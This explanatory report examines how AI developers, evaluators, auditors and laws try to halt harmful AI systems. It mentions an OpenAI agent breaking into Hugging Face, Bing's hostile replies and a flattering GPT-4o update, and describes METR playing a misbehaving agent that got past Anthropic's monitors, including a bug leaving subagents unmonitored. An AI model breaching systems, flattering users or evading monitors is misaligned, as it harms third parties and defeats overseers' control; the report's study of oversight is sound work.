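Safety staff have more power over models in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system the company introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

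Under this rule, an unresolved doubt is enough for a pause, which reverses the burden of proof that the expert testers faced over the flattering GPT-4o update. The rule should also make staff less afraid of pausing a run by mistake, because they can point to it if they do.

The means of stopping a model have also improved. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, November 2026) reported that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a separate mechanism cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The human decision takes longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to clear it. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour before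 anyone stopped it, even if everyone followed the rule.

OpenAI does not explain what happens if the research team wants to continue and the safety team wants to pause. It also does not give the safety team a veto over restarting.

None of this would have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation given by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI needed better detection before any power to pause could be useful. It estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

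A short pause in one run costs a company far less than withholding a finished model, so the company has good reason to let staff pause runs while its leaders keep control of releases. Staff are therefore most likely to have the authority to halt work when a halt would cost the company little. Pausing one of the largest runs can cost more because it can delay the next model. In its public accounts, OpenAI doesn't name who decided to pause and restart runs of that kind.

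### The GPT-4 test in India

A sign-off rule also fails if someone can run the system without waiting for approval. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and supplier of computing power, had a joint safety board to review new models before deployment. Late that year, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested an early version on Bing search users in India without the board's approval.

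Kevin Roose reported the episode in The New York Times in June 2024, drawing on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that it had included results from an early version of GPT-4 in small tests, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. These two claims are less certain because he was repeating what others had told him.

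Keach Hagey adds in her book *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. The directors had just left a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.

Microsoft launched its new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, in February 2023. Some users soon got hostile or threatening replies, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. There is no public evidence that the Indian test caused serious harm, or that a review would have found the problem. But the episode weakens the idea that a sign-off rule is enough by itself. The joint board had the right to review the model, but Microsoft could run it without the board's help and seems to have faced no penalty for doing so. If the model had needed an access key that only the board could issue, Microsoft would at least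 have had to ask the board before running it.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist at the time, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team did research and had no formal say over releases.

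Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

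Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company of his own. OpenAI set up a safety committee of its board later that month.

The public accounts describe no release that the team tried and failed to stop, so the episode provides little evidence about whether leaders ignore correct warnings. It is better evidence of how much an internal team depends on the company for resources. Leaders could limit what Superalignment did without overruling it or disputing its findings, because they controlled its computers. A monitor with a veto would be in the same position if it lacked the resources to run the tests that would justify using it.

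OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since, and outsiders have struggled to tell what the changes mean. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month, but OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which agree that OpenAI had given separate senior staff responsibility for areas such as hacking and biological risk. OpenAI said that they all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

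The merger could help, since safety staff who work closely with researchers may hear of a danger earlier. It could also leave them reporting to someone who wants the research to move quickly. Dividing the work by subject also risks nobody noticing a danger that spans two subjects, unless Jain or the Safety Advisory Group combines the evidence from both.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager. Neither side disputes these facts.

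OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

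The three gave different accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni, who was working on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang wrote that the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

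On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a news site that had published an article on the subject. They warned that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict METR's work.

The dispute is over whether the three employees broke the rules and whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle either question, and it may have legal reasons not to. The company told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). That wording suggests that some of the conduct involved that work, which fits part of Korbak's account, but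 it doesn't establish whether he broke a rule while doing it.

One fear expressed in the letter did not come true. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of OpenAI's first four embedded assessors. That would be an odd choice if OpenAI had wanted to be rid of METR. But OpenAI could still have wanted tighter control over what its own employees told METR, so the appointment doesn't settle why it dismissed the three.

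Colleagues had to decide what to do without knowing the reason for the dismissal. Suppose a safety researcher would lose $1 million in pay and unvested shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she believes that objecting to a release raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, the objection costs her $50,000 on average. That cost depends on what she believes about the company, so an unexplained dismissal can discourage objections even if the company had excellent grounds for it.

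Giving safety staff complete job security would also cause problems. They may know how to bypass a model's safeguards or how its monitoring works, and a company that could not dismiss them for leaking such details would probably share less with them. The three had no independent person to examine the evidence and decide whether the stated reason was true. OpenAI made the rules on sensitive information, investigated the alleged breaches and chose the penalty. Even if an employer did all this fairly, outsiders would have trouble confirming it.

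### What whistleblower laws add

After OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from these terms. In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the group were not illegal.

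California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report such a danger even if the company has broken no law. The report can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Companies may not punish these employees for reporting or use contracts to prevent it.

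Under SB 53, an employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. In a case like the October dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce evidence of the misconduct it alleges. But SB 53 may not apply there, because its list of people who can receive protected reports does not include outside evaluators. If Korbak lost his job over an otherwise unprotected conversation with METR, this law would probably not help him, though other employment laws might.

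The act also sets a high bar for the danger, defining a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The concerns of testers who felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly "off" would have fallen far short of that. Even a tester who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% might hesitate, because a court could later rule that this wasn't reasonable cause.

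European law is broader in some respects. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors and former workers, and in some cases people who go to the press, for example when they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger. However, because it covers reports of breaches, it may not protect someone who reports a danger that the AI Act permits.

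All these protections reduce what a monitor stands to lose by speaking up. If the researcher in the example could count on a court to restore most of what she lost, her objection might cost her $10,000 instead of $50,000, and she would be more likely to make it. Leaders might then hear of dangers that monitors would otherwise have been too afraid to report. But the protections don't change what leaders decide once they have heard. In the example of the release worth 100, the firm would have gone ahead at a 10% chance of danger however secure the monitor's job was.

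Whistleblowing can also be slow compared with a release. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a monthly update, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating. An employee who filed an anonymous report on the day of that announcement might have received the first required update after the launch. The company could respond faster, but the law does not require it to hold the release while it investigates.

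An employee can instead report directly to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed. These penalties give a company a reason to follow its published framework. But OpenAI's framework allows its leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so a rejection alone would not be a violation for an employee to report.

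## What can outside evaluators and auditors do when a developer does not act?

A developer cannot fire an outside evaluator's staff for an unwelcome finding, but it can ignore the finding and deny the evaluator further access.

Evaluators investigate open questions, such as whether a model would deceive the people who run it. Auditors check a system or a company against a rule or standard. Most outsiders who have examined the largest AI models have been evaluators, while auditors have a longer record with narrower systems such as hiring software.

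Until recently, evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model over a remote connection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies.

### METR's three weeks inside Anthropic

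In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, describes this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems.

The METR employee played a misbehaving agent and found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), getting past the monitors took only modest effort, but they would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the employee did.

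One of the weaknesses was a bug that left unmonitored any subagents, which are helpers an AI agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. METR had no power to require the fix, so in this pilot monitoring worked without the authority to halt deployment.

It was also an easy case because METR could demonstrate the flaw, which left little room to argue about its motives, and the repair was evidently quick. As in the earlier example of a release worth 100, a firm needs little evidence to accept a repair that requires little sacrifice. Anthropic might have responded differently if the only remedy had been to switch off its internal agents for a month.

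Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had declined to fix the weaknesses. METR could still have told the public, because it included the pilot's findings in a wider risk report that it could publish without the approval of the four participating companies. But a detailed description of an open gap in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it. So when a developer refuses to act, publicity would be most useful as pressure, but the evaluator also has the most reason to keep the details private.

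### The terms of October and November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

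OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe many of the conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
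|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it for certain sensitive material | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public material |
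| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Say over release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only two days after publishing its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

METR's work at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within the agreed limits, METR can choose what to look for and can sample saved versions of the model and records from the monitoring system. It may learn of a danger while the run can still be stopped, but OpenAI would have to stop it.

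Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about that model. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about models at the internal-only stage, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if OpenAI's management dislikes them. That committee can delay launches, but the law does not require it to act on the findings.

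*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule about Apollo's interviews with OpenAI employees. Apollo may not publish information based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds logs that confirm this, it can publish the fact, subject to redaction. If it finds no logs and OpenAI won't attest to the claim, readers learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Requiring logs or attestation is sensible because employees can be wrong about systems they don't run. But interviews are most valuable for learning what nobody wrote down, and this rule makes such information the hardest to publish.

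Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with an awkward concern would then have to let OpenAI know about the conversation. After the dismissals of October 2026, some employees may prefer to keep quiet.

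Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI runs it voluntarily, but he thought it fell short of Sam Altman's promise, a criticism that will look premature if OpenAI expands access next year.

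### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR was reviewing Anthropic's written assessments of its own risks before the company gave METR desks. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with changes the two had discussed. The updated review came in May, when customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months.

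On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined a later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

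METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

METR expected its next engagements to have different terms, and two publications on 5 November drew on much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had by then worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That work began in August, so the October review cannot have persuaded Anthropic to allow it.

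In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the kinds of evidence affected. Readers must therefore largely trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

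In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The public learned how close the estimate was to two only because an outsider had read the private version.

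METR published its doubt about the threshold 113 days after the date the assessment described. If the models had been dangerous in July, a correct verdict in November would have come too late to prevent the first four months of harm. Faster reviews would solve that problem. But it would still be unclear how Anthropic would respond to an embedded evaluator who thought a model was too dangerous to run, because METR agreed in both October and November that the risk had been low.

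### Where an evaluator can take an ignored finding

Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for a finding that a developer has not dealt with.

A developer and an evaluator can proceed without agreeing on a procedure for handling findings, as seems to have happened in the Anthropic pilot. This requires the least from the developer, so it may be the easiest way to get an assessment started. But nothing ensures that findings reach anyone senior, and the evaluator has no formal way to object to a poor response.

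They can instead name a senior employee who must review each finding and oversee the response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could do this. This would make someone accountable, and the team under examination could not quietly suppress the result. But the employee may have reasons to play down bad news, or may lack the influence to get an expensive remedy approved.

An evaluator could also take a concern to a body above management, such as the board or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. This works only if the body is independent of management and can compel the company to act. The evaluator and the company must also agree in advance how serious a concern has to be before it goes to that body, which is difficult. Unless the assessment is continuous, the evaluator may not discover until the next visit that the company did nothing.

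Finally, evaluators and auditors can report to a government body, which may have powers to investigate or to order a remedy. But as long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that fears legal trouble from such reports may decline to invite evaluators, or may invite them only when it expects good results.

The GovAI paper recommends the senior employee and the board for now, with government as a later backstop. It also proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers publish which recommendations they will follow and why they reject the others. A developer would then have to defend an override in public. But a dispute over a release as quick as Astra's could begin and end between two quarterly reports.

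Under all four arrangements, someone other than the evaluator decides whether to halt deployment. This has an advantage, because an evaluator who had approved a release might find it awkward to report later that the model was dangerous. The disadvantage is that the evaluator's influence depends entirely on the person who receives the finding.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on the subject in September 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to:

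- use independent evaluators, who keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings;
- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree;
- allow evaluators to publish their methods and findings, subject to limited redaction, and to talk to the board without a filter;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including by securing their funding;
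- give them the access of a highly privileged employee, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI's November terms meet some of these conditions. The company chose several organisations, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the board's safety committee. The approved list of contacts in Apollo's pilot is harder to reconcile with candid conversation. The letter's conditions do not include a say for evaluators over release, so a company could meet them all and still release a model against every evaluator's advice.

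### New York City's bias audits

An auditor can point to a written requirement, which should make a bad result harder to dismiss. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act, as Charnock and colleagues note. There is earlier evidence from New York City, though it concerns a different kind of AI.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool will be used.

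The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.7 has met the audit requirement and may go on using the tool, unless doing so breaks another law.

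In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

Those figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules apply only when a tool largely replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or is ignoring them.

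Nearly all of the eighteen audits that employers chose to publish reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law did not apply to them. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the tools other employers were using.

Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They concluded that the law relied on transparency to change employers' behaviour and did not stop employers from using biased tools.

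The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek fines, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found its enforcement ineffective. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

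Local Law 144 therefore only partly supports the thesis that warnings fail because the people giving them cannot halt deployment. The auditors could not stop an employer from using a tool, and even a terrible audit result would not have required the employer to stop. But the city did ban the use of unaudited tools, and the ban achieved little because employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them and the department detected few violations. Giving auditors a veto would not have affected employers who never hired an auditor.

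### Certificates that a product needs before sale

In the European Union, some auditors can keep a product off the market by declining to approve it. These auditors, called notified bodies, are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate to check products against EU law. Manufacturers of many medical devices have needed certificates from them for decades.

The EU's AI Act extends this arrangement to some AI systems. A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and refuses a certificate if the AI system does not meet the requirements. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops complying and the provider does not correct the fault by a deadline. It must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

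A notified body is in a much stronger position than an embedded assessor. The provider must give it the data used to train and test the system where the assessment requires them. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body can run its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. A provider who withholds evidence doesn't get the certificate. But when OpenAI turns down a request from Transluce, Transluce can only report the refusal, and OpenAI can still release its models.

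The AI Act applies this procedure only to certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, and their providers may assess the systems themselves if they fully apply recognised technical standards. AI in a medical device goes through the existing system for devices. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, do their own assessments. General-purpose models such as Astra don't need a certificate from a notified body.

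An auditor with the power to refuse certification can still fail, as happened with the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse. The company filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not examine the company's business records or test the implants. It never found the fraud, so it had no reason to withhold a certificate. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced audits of device manufacturers compulsory.

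Certification can also block products that are safe. After the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, there were too few notified bodies (the organizations that certify devices) to recertify existing products in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to avoid shortages. Without the extension, hospitals could have lost safe devices because no one was available to assess them. Requiring certificates for large AI models would carry a similar risk, since few people outside the developers have the expertise to assess the models.

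### How payment, access and repeat business affect findings

Manufacturers usually choose and pay their notified body, and employers do the same with bias auditors. Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a failing report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor $200,000 on average. The auditor can avoid that loss without lying, by choosing a gentler test or giving the client the benefit of the doubt.

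Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) measured this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

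Under the normal system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The auditors could not close a plant, but they reported to a regulator that could, so accurate information was enough to change behaviour. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone.

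A client who chooses the auditor can also try several. If each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, a developer that can hire up to three, each judging independently, and publish only a favourable report has a 49% chance of obtaining a wrongful pass. The AI Act makes this harder by requiring providers to declare that they have not submitted the same application to another notified body, and by requiring notified bodies to tell each other about certificates they have refused.

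Most of the embedded assessors avoid the simplest conflict of interest, which is being paid by the company they assess. METR is funded by donations and had recently raised commitments of about $71 million, according to a funding update from August 2026. It took no payment from Anthropic for the work published in November, though it used free computing from the company. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thought its work looked much like contracting, since the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire valued its independence.

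An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. If METR published a finding that infuriated Anthropic, it would keep its donors but might lose its access to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Gyges also doubts METR's independence for social reasons, quoting METR's disclosure that some staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

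METR's record gives some reason to discount this worry. METR criticised one of Anthropic's reports in May, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access in August. After criticising another report in October, METR published two further assessments in November. Expelling an evaluator soon after a harsh report would also make a developer look bad. But METR was criticising the quality of Anthropic's evidence, and it agreed with the company that the risk was low. A finding that threatened an important release would test the relationship much more.

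An evaluator who returns already knows the systems and where to look, and can check whether the company made the promised repairs. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour a continuous presence. To limit the loss of independence, they suggest rotating staff, having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings, and imposing a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer. Each measure has a drawback in a field with so few experts. Rotation wastes knowledge, for example, and a waiting period makes recruitment harder. But a developer can time one-off reviews for when it expects a good result.

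Access also affects findings even when everyone is honest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of a company's ten internal systems has a serious flaw, and an assessor may examine only three. If the assessor would catch any flaw in those three and finds none, the chance of a flaw somewhere is still 23%. The assessor can truthfully report that it found no problem, but a hurried reader may conclude that there is none. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, which should help readers avoid this mistake.

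In Gujarat, the researchers stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. Unpaid evaluators would similarly need someone other than the developer to guarantee their access. Anthropic and OpenAI still decide which evaluators get access and for how long.

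## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and what is missing when they are not?

Cases such as the GPT-4o update show how a single warning can fail, but not how often harmful AI systems keep running or how often this happens because nobody had the authority to stop them. Perez tried to measure both with the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public collection of reported AI harms and near misses.

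### Counting the stops

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, the oldest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding instrument, a fixed set of questions with rules for borderline answers, and then applied it to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answered the questions for each incident after reading the database's summary and up to eight reports.

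The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm. This step removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. For each remaining incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Where the models' answers differed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had set beforehand.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The table divides up the other 241.

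| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Private decisions were the largest single group of stops. One example is Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist and antisemitic posts. Agencies and courts, which can overrule a company that wants to continue, together made 99 of the stops. Technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the fewest.

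Perez's definition of a stop is narrow and hard to apply consistently. It excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. Perez records no stop in the 2016 case of a security robot that ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall, although the mall docked its robots within days. But Perez does record a stop in 2018, when Uber suspended its testing programme after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Both withdrawals came too late for the victim, and both could have prevented a repeat. A looser definition would put the share of unstopped systems below 80%.

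### What the unstopped cases lacked

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible only if someone first created the missing authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases).

Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years, although critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Stopping would have been technically trivial, since a judge can disregard a score. Perez argues that its use continued because no institution had the job of reviewing, suspending or withdrawing the program. Classifying COMPAS as a case of missing authority is debatable, though it makes the case look like strong support for the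 thesis that warnings fail without halting authority. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS in 2016 and allowed its use at sentencing within cautionary limits. If the court could have forbidden that use, the authority to stop it existed and the court chose not to exercise it.

One of Perez's examples of missing technology is a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky. Stopping the crash would have required a way of detecting the hazard that did not yet exist, so Perez's category of missing technology can include failures to notice danger. His scale has no separate category for these failures, so the study can't properly test the rival explanation that oversight usually fails because nobody detects the problem.

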